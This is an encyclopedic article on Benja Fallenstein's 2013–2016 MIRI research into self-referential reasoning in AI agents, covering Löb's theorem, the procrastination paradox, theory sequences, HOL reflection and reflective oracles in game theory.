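# Benja Fallenstein's research on self-reference in AI agents at MIRI, 2013–2016

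## Why a proof-based agent cannot approve its own copy

Benja Fallenstein (some papers print Benya) was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research on the safety of advanced AI. From 2013 to 2016 Fallenstein studied what goes wrong when an agent reasons about itself, about the successors it builds, or about other agents that reason about it. Nearly all of this was joint work, much of it with Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the research agenda this work belongs to. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, later backed a related project. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Kumar, 2016) gives the recommended grant as $250,000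 and lists among the project's aims toy models of agents that accept correction and formal foundations for agents that are part of the world they act on.

The agenda rests partly on a conjecture about how superhuman AI might arrive. Instead of specifying such a system themselves, people may build a less capable one that improves its own code or designs a replacement. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system judges the next. Soares and Fallenstein argue that existing methods could check that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that it would be harder to verify an artificial general that has to run a whole war with stratagems its makers never thought of.

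### The agent as an object in its own world

Most formal models of intelligence separate the agent from its environment. The agent sends out actions and receives observations, and nothing else passes between the two. AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter defined, works this way. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) compared this separation to dualism, the doctrine that the mind is separate from the body. They warned that an agent may behave very riskily if it does not recognise that outside events can alter its memory or processor.

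They took the line away in two stages. First they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes a next version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will really run, which may differ from the proposal. Then they let the environment do the computing too, so that the agent gets only as much processing as the world around it supplies. Separate actions and observations become unnecessary, since both are just changes in the agent's state. What remains is a history h of states, with the value

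V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) · [γₜ · u(hs) + V(hs)]

The sum runs over possible next states s, and hs is the history h with s added. The function ρ gives the probability that the world produces s next, u scores the history between 0 and 1, and the discount γₜ keeps the total finite. The only choice left is the first state, a program no longer than the programmers are ready to write.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. The agent is a patch of cells, and it scores 1 for each step that its "heart", a certain pattern inside the patch, survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best starting patch is the one that evades or blocks them for longest. Once the automaton is running, the edge of the patch may blur or disappear.

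In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares explained what this means for self-modification in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. AIXI assumes that its future versions will choose the best actions. An agent of Orseau and Ring's kind cannot assume this, because its future self is another object in the environment. It has to establish that its future self will behave well, much as it would for any other machine. This lets the agent compare a complete redesign with leaving its code unchanged, using the same tools to evaluate both.

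In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein also built Botworld, a grid world in which people can write down such situations and run them. Each cell is either a wall or a square, and a square can hold any number of robots and items. Every robot carries a register machine, a simple computer that runs for a fixed number of ticks per step and leaves a command in its output register. Robots can move, lift and drop items, build other robots from parts, take them apart, and inspect the exact state of another robot's program. The player's score depends on the items carried by any robots in the player's home square at the end. The player's first robot may well have rewritten or replaced itself by then.

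The usual split between agent and environment assumes that an agent affects the world only through its outputs, and a small game in Botworld shows where this fails. Suppose a robot searches for the best program it could have run and then copies that program's output. Under the usual split, the robot is guaranteed to do as well as the program it found. But suppose a second robot holds a valuable item, reads the first robot's code, and brings the item home only if that code is the shortest program that never acts. The first robot can output "do nothing" at every step and still lose, because its code is a search procedure. It can win only by overwriting itself with that shortest program. Botworld does have a boundary around robots, since their parts and registers are basic objects not made of smaller cells, but other robots can breach it, which is enough to make games like this one possible.

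### What a theory can prove about itself

An agent that wants near certainty about code will look for a proof, so the limits of formal logic apply to it. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Because numbers can encode any text, PA can also express statements about programs and proofs, including its own proofs. So can ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA and suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

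A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger property, and an agent that acts on theorems needs it. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and at least the strength of PA can prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness. A theory can also be consistent without being sound. For example, adding the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA produces a theory that is consistent, because by Gödel's theorem PA cannot refute the axiom, but unsound, because the axiom is false.

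Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, is sharper. If a theory T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T already proves φ. It follows from Gödel's theorem in a few steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", and add "not φ" to T as a new axiom.
2. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of φ, because such a proof would make φ true.
3. If T has no proof of φ, then adding "not φ" to T leads to no contradiction. So the enlarged theory has just proved its own consistency.
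4. By Gödel's theorem the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent. T together with "not φ" yields a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

A consistent T can thus vouch for its own proofs only where the vouching is idle, for statements that it proves anyway.

### The suggester-verifier agent

Ideally, an agent would look at a smarter successor with similar methods and conclude, in the words of Soares and Fallenstein, "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well". The agent can't rely on simulation instead, because if it could work out in advance what its successor will do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked on the same problem at MIRI, named this observation the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. In a formal model, it becomes a rule that the parent may refer to its successor's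 actions only inside quantifiers. The parent may prove "for every observation, whatever the successor does will be safe", but it may not rely on a list of what the successor does in each case.

Fallenstein and Soares called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection and surveyed it in a 2015 technical report. In the abstract, included in MIRI's *New report* announcement, they grant that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They chose proofs as the best formal model then available of reasoning about a system in the abstract. The standard framework of expected utility maximisation does not capture such reasoning because it does not respect the Vingean principle. In their 2014 paper, they also describe logic as a natural tool for reasoning about source code, though a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment.

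The agent in the 2014 paper makes only one decision. It makes one observation o and picks one action a, which includes both what it does outwardly and what state it leaves itself in. Rewriting its code is therefore an action, and so is leaving the code alone. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking a after seeing o. The agent needs only a definition of this function in the language of set theory, so that it can prove things about it, and never has to calculate it.

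The design has two parts besides a proof checker. A fallback policy fb names a default action fb(o) for every observation. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, may propose some other action a, and has to hand over with it a formal proof, in a theory T, of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o))

If the proof checks out, the agent takes a. If the proof has a flaw, or the suggester returns nothing, the agent takes fb(o). Anyone who believes the theorems of T can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it takes either the fallback action or one that T proves is no worse. The fallback can be as simple as doing nothing, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but won't solve the world's problems, so any improvement has to come from the suggester's proposals.

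Now let the action a be a rewrite, one that leaves behind a successor with the same architecture. The successor has a fallback fb′ and a theory T′ of its own. Write new(o′) for what it will do on seeing o′, and EU′ for expected utility at that later point. The parent needs two facts about the world, both provable in T. One says what the rewrite amounts to:

EU(o, a) = P(break) · U(break) + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, new(o′))

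Here "break" covers the chance that the boundary between agent and environment gives way, so that the successor never gets to observe and act in the normal manner. The other fact is that the successor's default behaviour would be good enough:

P(break) · U(break) + Σ P(o′) · EU′(o′, fb′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fb(o))

Both are reasonable things to assume about a modest rewrite. To join them, the parent has to show that the successor never does worse than its own fallback, that is, for every o′,

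EU′(o′, new(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′))

The required inequality then follows by substitution, so the parent can approve the rewrite. The argument also satisfies the Vingean principle, because the successor's action appears only under "for every o′".

The proof of this last inequality ought to be easy, because the programmers have already been through it once. By reading the successor's source code, T can prove that on every observation one of two things happens. Either the successor takes its fallback action, and the two sides are equal, or its checker has accepted a proof in T′ that the chosen action is at least as good as the fallback. In the second case T has established that the inequality is provable in T′. It still has to get from there to the inequality itself, and for this Fallenstein and Soares need an extra assumption. For every property φ, T must prove:

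for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

In words, whatever T′ proves is true. If the successor is a copy, T′ is T, so T must include an axiom that its own theorems are true. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, produces an extension of ZFC with exactly this axiom about itself. But when φ is "0 = 1", the axiom states that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, T can then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is therefore inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the checker would allow any action.

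Löb's theorem also rules out the weaker option of having the parent trust T only about comparisons between an action and the successor's fallback. If T proves that every provable comparison of this kind is true, then T already proves every such comparison: for all o′ and all a′, EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′)). This implies that no policy is worse than the successor's fallback, and a theory meant to keep an agent safe should not prove that.

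This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013. The programmers accept the design because they believe T to be sound, and they don't have to prove that belief inside T. The agent can rely only on T, so it cannot use the argument that satisfied its makers. It can still approve a successor whose behavior it can work out completely, such as a machine that does the same thing whatever it observes, by proving the comparison directly, but it cannot approve a successor as capable as itself.

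### The button

Fallenstein and Soares give a reason for caution about treating this obstacle as a mere defect that a cleverer logic could remove. Suppose an agent's goal is to get a certain button pressed, no matter when. It can press now, or it can wait and face the same situation a moment later with the same code. EU(press) is 1, EU(wait) is the expected utility of whatever the agent does next, and pressing is the fallback.

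If this agent fully trusts its own theory, it can reason that at the next step it will either press or wait. If it presses, waiting now is worth 1. If it waits, it will have found a proof that EU(wait) ≥ EU(press), and since whatever it proves is true, waiting now is again worth at least 1. Either way, EU(wait) ≥ EU(press). The agent is allowed to wait when it has a proof of this inequality, so once the suggester supplies this one, it waits. The same proof is valid at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. The definition of EU(wait) is then circular, because it sets the value of waiting equal to itself, an equation that any number satisfies.

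This is called the procrastination paradox. The example assumes that the agent does not care when it presses the button, since an agent that lost a little value with each delay would have a reason to press it at once. But a theory that proves all its own theorems are true is inconsistent regardless of the agent's preferences.

If the agent uses plain ZFC instead, it can no longer assume that what it proves is true, so the argument for waiting fails. No valid proof reaches the checker, and the agent takes its fallback action, which is to press the button. It presses because of the same refusal to trust its own proofs that looked like a defect. Unfortunately, this refusal also blocks harmless changes. The agent cannot use this argument to justify switching to a faster suggester, even if everything else stays the same.

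A remedy for the Löbian obstacle must therefore also restore trust without bringing back the reasoning by which the agent never presses the button. Informally, that reasoning needs no axioms or proof checkers, only enough confidence in the successor's judgement. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a system based on probabilities instead of proofs, which Paul Christiano and others had designed to get round the obstacle, procrastinates in almost the same way. This is their best evidence that the difficulty is more than a quirk of formal logic, though it comes from only one other system.

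### Gödel machines

The best-known design for a self-improving agent of this type, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, predates this work. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite serves its goal better than continuing unchanged. Orseau and Ring had already found that it cannot predict, even in principle, that people might alter its code from outside. Fallenstein and Soares claim that it also faces the Löbian obstacle. They describe a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent with the same fallback. The description is close but not exact, because their model moves in large discrete steps and Schmidhuber's does not. Their argument relies on two features that both models share, namely that the machine checks its rewrites in a formal theory and that it continues unchanged by default.

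Suppose a Gödel machine considers turning itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It cannot prove that the theory is consistent, so it cannot show that the new machine's checker will accept only good rewrites. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this restriction undesirable.

The default of staying unchanged also causes a problem. To approve any rewrite, the machine must prove that the rewrite would do better than the default, but it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the checker would accept any proposal. The suggester might then happen to propose the best possible policy, with a proof that exploits the contradiction. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that staying unchanged would be less than perfect, and so it can never prove that a rewrite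 would do better.

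## Partial ways to trust an endless line of successors

Fallenstein reduced the Löbian obstacle to a small game in an August 2012 forum post titled *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The player starts with a score of 1. Each round, an opponent picks a computer program and shows the player its source code. The player can then take the winnings, double down or self-destruct. Taking the winnings ends the game, and self-destructing loses everything. If the player doubles down, the score doubles and the program makes the choice in the next round.

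The opponent will cause a self-destruction if it can, so the player must accept only programs that never self-destruct and that themselves accept only programs that never self-destruct, and so on without end. An agent that rewrites itself must meet the same requirement. The game leaves out the comparison of expected utilities before and after a rewrite, so every rewrite is either safe or unsafe.

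One family of players uses a sequence of theories. PA(0) is PA, and PA(n+1) adds to PA(n), for every statement φ, the axiom "if PA(n) proves φ, then φ". The program AI(n) searches a huge but finite number of PA(n)'s theorems. It doubles down if it finds a theorem that the program on offer is safe, and otherwise takes the winnings.

Suppose the opponent shows AI(6) to AI(7). PA(7) can prove that AI(6) accepts only programs that PA(6) proves safe. It also has the axiom that whatever PA(6) proves is true, so AI(7) concludes that AI(6) is safe and doubles down. If the opponent instead shows AI(7) a copy of itself, the same argument would require PA(7) to prove that whatever PA(7) proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. If the opponent offers AI(6), then AI(5), and so on, the sequence ends at AI(0), which has no weaker theory to rely on, and starting from a higher number only delays this.

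A program can avoid the difficulty by containing a copy of its own source code and accepting any program that matches it, a technique called quining. Wei Dai, who had earlier proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), devised a version that also accepts many variants of itself. Yudkowsky objected in the post's comments that every quining design he and Herreshoff had considered treats "modify myself" as a special kind of decision. If such an agent built a copy of itself out of transistors, the copy would be an ordinary object in its environment, so the special rule would not cover it.

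### One theory for every level

Fallenstein's own answer was a theory that one can read as any rung of a ladder. The name, parametric polymorphism, comes from programming, where a function written for an unspecified type of data works on any type. Here the unspecified thing is a number, κ, which Fallenstein adds to the language of PA without fixing its value. The theory consists of the axioms of PA and, for every statement φ, the axiom

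if κ > 0 and φ is provable, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ

"Provable" means provable in this same theory, so the theory includes some trust in its own proofs. Löb's theorem does not make it inconsistent, though, because it cannot infer its own consistency from the axiom for "0 = 1". That inference would require a proof that κ > 0, which the theory cannot give because its axioms also hold when κ is 0.

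Fallenstein's follow-up, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012), sketches a proof that the theory is sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails and the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose that every theorem is true when κ is n, and let κ be n + 1. If φ is provable, it is true with n in place of κ. Since n is κ − 1, the axiom for φ is true. By induction, the theorems are true for every value of κ.

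The player that uses this theory doubles down when it finds a proof that the program on offer is "safe for κ steps". A program is safe for n steps if no chain of doublings that starts with it leads to a self-destruction within n steps. The player can accept a copy of itself by the following argument, which it can carry out in its own theory:

1. If the player accepts a program p, the theory proves that p is safe for κ steps.
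2. By the axiom, if κ > 0, then p is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. So the player accepts only programs that are safe for κ − 1 steps, and it never self-destructs on its own move. It is therefore safe for κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show.

The argument does not depend on how many theorems the player searches, so the player will also accept a version of itself that searches far more. Because the theory is sound for every κ, whatever the player accepts is safe for any finite number of steps.

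The proof in the original post used a different axiom schema and was wrong, in part because it did not distinguish the symbol κ from the numeral for its value inside quoted statements. Fallenstein posted the new schema a day later, then noticed that it did not allow statements about an arbitrary program p, which step 2 needs. A fuller version, posted on 22 August, allowed them.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed the device in their 2013 draft on tiling agents, but they thought κ was an odd thing for a rational agent to believe in. Nothing in the world corresponds to κ, yet the agent approves a successor because it will be safe for κ steps. An outsider who has seen the soundness proof knows that this covers every finite number of steps, but the agent can't conclude this in its own theory, because that would amount to proving the theory consistent.

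Tiling means that an agent approves a successor with the same design and goals, which can approve another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky says that such methods solve little of the problem. They get around the obstacle for agents that reason by logic in a deterministic world. The draft has only a crude extension to probabilities, and no good criterion for an agent with limited computing power to decide whether a rewrite is an improvement.

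### Sequences with no last theory

The ladder of theories fails because it has a lowest theory. Gödel's theorem rules out a circle of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent, because the first could then combine the proofs to prove its own consistency. But the theorem does not rule out a sequence that descends forever, with each theory proving the next consistent.

Herreshoff had found such a sequence, which appears in the 2013 draft. Each of its theories proves that everything the next one proves is true, so an agent that uses one of them can fully trust a successor that uses the next. The theories are consistent but unsound. Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein showed that this is unavoidable, because if a computable sequence has full trust at every step, its theories have only nonstandard models. These are structures that satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers"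 larger than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, "the button is pressed at some time" can be true even if that time is one of the extra numbers, which no clock will ever reach. This is another form of the procrastination paradox.

In December 2013 Christiano and Fallenstein gave up some of the trust to get soundness back. A short note by Fallenstein (2013), *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines

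T(n) = PA + "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent"

For each n, PA can check mechanically whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the result is always negative, so T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent. But PA cannot prove that this works for all n at once.

The note derives the consistency of these theories from that of ZFC:

1. Reason inside ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. PA can verify this, so the extra axiom of T(n) adds nothing, and T(n) is equivalent to PA.
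2. T(n−1) is then equivalent to PA plus "PA is consistent", T(n−2) to PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on up to T(0). ZFC can prove all of these consistent.
3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T(0) is consistent", or equivalently "if T(0) is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
4. Now step outside ZFC and suppose that T(0) really were inconsistent. ZFC could check the contradiction and would go on to prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC would be inconsistent.

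So if ZFC is consistent, T(0) is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because if T(n+1) were inconsistent, T(n) would prove both that T(n+1) is consistent and that it is inconsistent. Soundness follows easily, because the only axiom that T(n) adds to PA has a true conclusion, namely that T(n+1) is consistent.

An agent would like to know more about its successor's theory than that it is consistent, but consistency is enough for one type of goal. A Π1 statement asserts that every number passes some mechanical check. "The world is never destroyed" is an example, provided that a computer could work out whether the world has been destroyed by any given time. If T(n+1) proved a false Π1 statement, some number would fail the check, PA could verify the failure, and T(n+1) would be inconsistent. T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent, so an agent using T(n) can accept every Π1 statement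 that T(n+1) proves, including "if the successor takes this action, the world is never destroyed". The argument fails for a goal such as getting the button pressed at some time, because no finite check can refute the claim that the button will be pressed. A consistent theory may therefore prove that claim even when it is false.

Each successor is also slightly weaker than its predecessor, since T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent and T(n+1) can't prove its own consistency. Fallenstein shows that the theories' strength eventually stops falling if it is measured by proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure. The ordinals never rise along the sequence, and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

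Logicians had already studied such sequences. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a computable sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. The same theorem rules out any computably listed sequence of consistent theories for which PA could prove, in general, that each theory proves the next one consistent. Christiano and Fallenstein added a simple construction and applied it to agents. Albert Visser built a counterpart to Herreshoff's sequence, in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, as long as no contradiction in set theory has turned up among the numbers so far. These theories are consistent, but each proves some false statement of the form "there is a number with this checkable property".

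A theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh shows more precisely why full trust fails. A theory is 2-consistent if it stays consistent when one adds any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where the part after "such that" can be checked mechanically. The theorem rules out any computably listed sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and a theory that fully trusts the next one can prove it 2-consistent, so Armstrong and Fallenstein's result follows. Such sequences do exist for 1-consistency, which is weaker than 2-consistency but stronger than plain consistency. Łełyk and Walsh also study sequences that no computer could list, where whether such a sequence exists depends on how one encodes it in arithmetic. These theorems are all about sequences of theories, so they don't cover parametric polymorphism,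 which uses one theory throughout, or agents that don't reason by proof.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Soares used a version of the κ idea in their 2014 paper and called it model polymorphism. A year later Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then a computer scientist at Cambridge, implemented it in HOL4, a program that constructs and checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015) describes their implementation, which supports inferences of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". To justify these inferences, they assume that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms cannot prove there is one. They use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, and they make sure that φ means the same inside the model as outside. Model polymorphism needs an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

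Fallenstein wrote code because theory alone might give a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important difficulty came from HOL's use of polymorphic types, a source the theory had not suggested.

The paper was one of five results that MIRI sent to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was considering funding MIRI in 2016. An outside reviewer called the project "high-risk-high-reward" and noted that it had no case study of a program that updates itself. The reviewer also found no sign that Fallenstein and Kumar had built an executable proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would seem to need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with this overview and added that the follow-up work was going slowly because HOL itself needed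 development. Soares wrote that MIRI wanted to push developers of verification tools towards tools that could handle adaptive systems, and did not intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

### Does self-improvement need proofs?

Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only where it is useful. Another thought that an agent that judged its own reliability by evidence, as people do, would probably not face the problem. Soares largely agreed with the second, noting that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But Soares argued that an approximation to a method that fails will probably fail too, so designers of heuristics still need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. An adviser also suggested giving agents enough reflection axioms for any chosen finite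 number of successors. Soares did not deny that this helps, but thought it treated a symptom that MIRI was using to look for a gap in the theory of reasoning.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement had made a similar argument: there were so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them was unlikely to be relevant. A chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions improves itself, and so, in a sense, does the Chinese economy, so the commenter questioned why anyone should study agents that prove theorems. Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it fails to do. In the announcement, he had compared the work to chess, arguing that someone who could not explain how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power would have no hope of designing a practical chess program.

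*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* also argues for proofs in particular. If every rewrite carries an independent risk of disaster, the risks accumulate, and even a one per cent risk per rewrite comes to about 63 per cent over a hundred rewrites. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk. This is a good reason not to rely on statistical testing alone for a long series of rewrites. It is a weaker reason to expect that proofs will be available, and Soares conceded to the reviewers that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build.

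Wei Dai had raised a different objection to *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* in 2012. Dai suggested that an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements might not face a Löbian problem, in which case work on proof-based agents would help little. Fallenstein expected the same kind of difficulty to return "in a different guise" once someone had a concrete proposal, and preferred to study it where the mathematics was better understood. The system of Christiano and others partly supports this expectation, because it procrastinates even though it uses probabilities.

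A later forum essay, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that every agent must believe that its own logic is sound, and that it holds this belief outside the logic, as the programmers of a suggester-verifier agent do. But to use this belief to approve a successor, an agent needs a rule for reasoning with it. If that rule allows full trust, the procrastination paradox returns.

### Tiling by expected utility

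Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) offer some first results of this kind, which they describe as sketches. Their agents maximise expected utility and follow UDT, which judges choices by the agent's beliefs before it has observed anything. In the paper, a design tiles if the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

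Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy (one action for every possible observation) in a single calculation. They assume a fair world, meaning that the agent's reward depends only on its effective behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. But this agent has already chosen all of its later self's actions, so the result does not meet the Vingean principle.

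UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate its own choices. For example, someone might ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second time, and ask again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it probably presses red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too. An agent with this weakness has a motive to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues can prove that UDT 1.0 tiles if they assume that such situations don't arise, but they find the proof unsatisfying because the agent's trust comes from that assumption rather than from how it decides.

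Their third theorem does better. The agent knows that its later choice will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, but not which action the rule will select, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle. But the theorem needs more assumptions. A self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and may not force further modifications. The agent also needs beliefs about its own expectations, which Demski and colleagues would like to place within a consistent theory of self-referential probability. And it must know, or overestimate, how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to a chess player who knows the value of the next move before finding the move, and they admit that it comes close to violating the principle.

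## Reflective oracles: predicting agents that predict you

An agent that judges its successor reasons in only one direction, because the successor acts later. When two agents meet, each has to predict the other, and each prediction depends on the other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

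Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other's code to predict it, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. A cleverer method of prediction doesn't help. If the first player chooses heads and the second predicts this, the second chooses tails. But if the first predicts that, it chooses tails as well. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly.

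Logicians sometimes imagine a computer with a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether a given ordinary program ever stops. A machine with this device can predict every ordinary program, but if both players have one, they still cannot in general predict each other.

Classical game theory avoids the problem by allowing mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads with probability 1/2. But classical game theory requires the players to be specified separately from the rest of the world, and a real opponent is a physical object in that world, like a rock or a cloud. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to derive equilibria from agents that treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, just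 as an embedded agent must treat its future self.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Their machines are Turing machines with two extra abilities: they can flip coins, and they can call an oracle O. A query to the oracle is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number between 0 and 1 and M is a machine that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1. M may itself call O. Roughly, the query asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

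- if P(M returns 1) > p, then O(M, p) is always 1
- if P(M returns 1) < p, then O(M, p) is always 0

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

The random case prevents a paradox. A machine M can use quining to refer to itself, call O(M, 1/2) to find out whether it is more likely to return 1 than 0, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, M would return 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1, making x equal to 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, making x equal to 0. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, so the oracle flips a fair coin and M returns 1 half the time. The coin can be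 biased in other cases. If M called O(M, 1/3) instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 2/3.

A machine can still use the oracle to estimate another machine's output probability to any desired precision. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. But it cannot rely on a definite answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold it asks about.

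### Why such an oracle exists

It is not obvious that one oracle can satisfy these conditions for every machine at once, since changing one answer changes the behaviour of other machines, which changes what the oracle should say about them. The proof describes a candidate by two infinite tables. One, query(M, p), gives the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other, eval(M), gives the probability that M returns 1. From any pair of tables, the following rules produce revised tables:

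1. Set query′(M, p) to 1 if eval(M) > p and to 0 if eval(M) < p. If they are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. Set eval′(M) by looking one step ahead. If M's first step leads to a state N, use eval(N). If M flips a coin or calls the oracle, average the values of the two possible next states, using the coin's odds or the odds in the query table. If M halts, use its actual output.

A pair of tables that is among its own revisions gives a reflective oracle. Induction on the number of steps shows that eval(M) then matches M's actual behavior, and the first rule is the definition of reflectivity. To show that such a fixed point exists, Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires that the allowed revisions always form a non-empty convex set and that they contain their own limits. Without the freedom in the first rule,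 the answer would jump from 0 to 1 as eval(M) passed p, and there might be no fixed point.

This approach descends from the 2013 probabilistic system that procrastinates almost as a fully trusting proof-based agent does. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász designed that system to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about those same probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does, but it may be wrong about exact values. The proof that such a system exists also uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Modal UDT, a decision theory written in provability logic, uses a different kind of fixed point.

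### From expected utility to Nash equilibrium

An agent with a reflective oracle can maximise expected utility without simulating anyone. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the environment, including any other agents, on the assumption that this agent's output is a. Utilities u lie between 0 and 1. Define a machine E that runs W for both actions and then returns 1 with probability

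(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2

E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. So the agent calls O(E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle must return 0, and the agent takes the $20. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and either choice is optimal. With more actions, the agent compares them in turn, keeping the best so far.

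Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let x be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and y the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability y by choosing heads and 1 − y by choosing tails, so the first player's machine E₁ returns 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. The second player wins when the choices differ, so E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

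If y were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 to the first player, who would always choose heads. Then x would be 1, E₂ would never return 1, and the second player would always choose tails, so y would be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, the same steps would make y equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. So y is 1/2, and a similar argument shows that x is too. These probabilities depend on the payoffs. If a match on tails paid the first player only 50 cents, y would have to be 1/3, while x would stay at 1/2.

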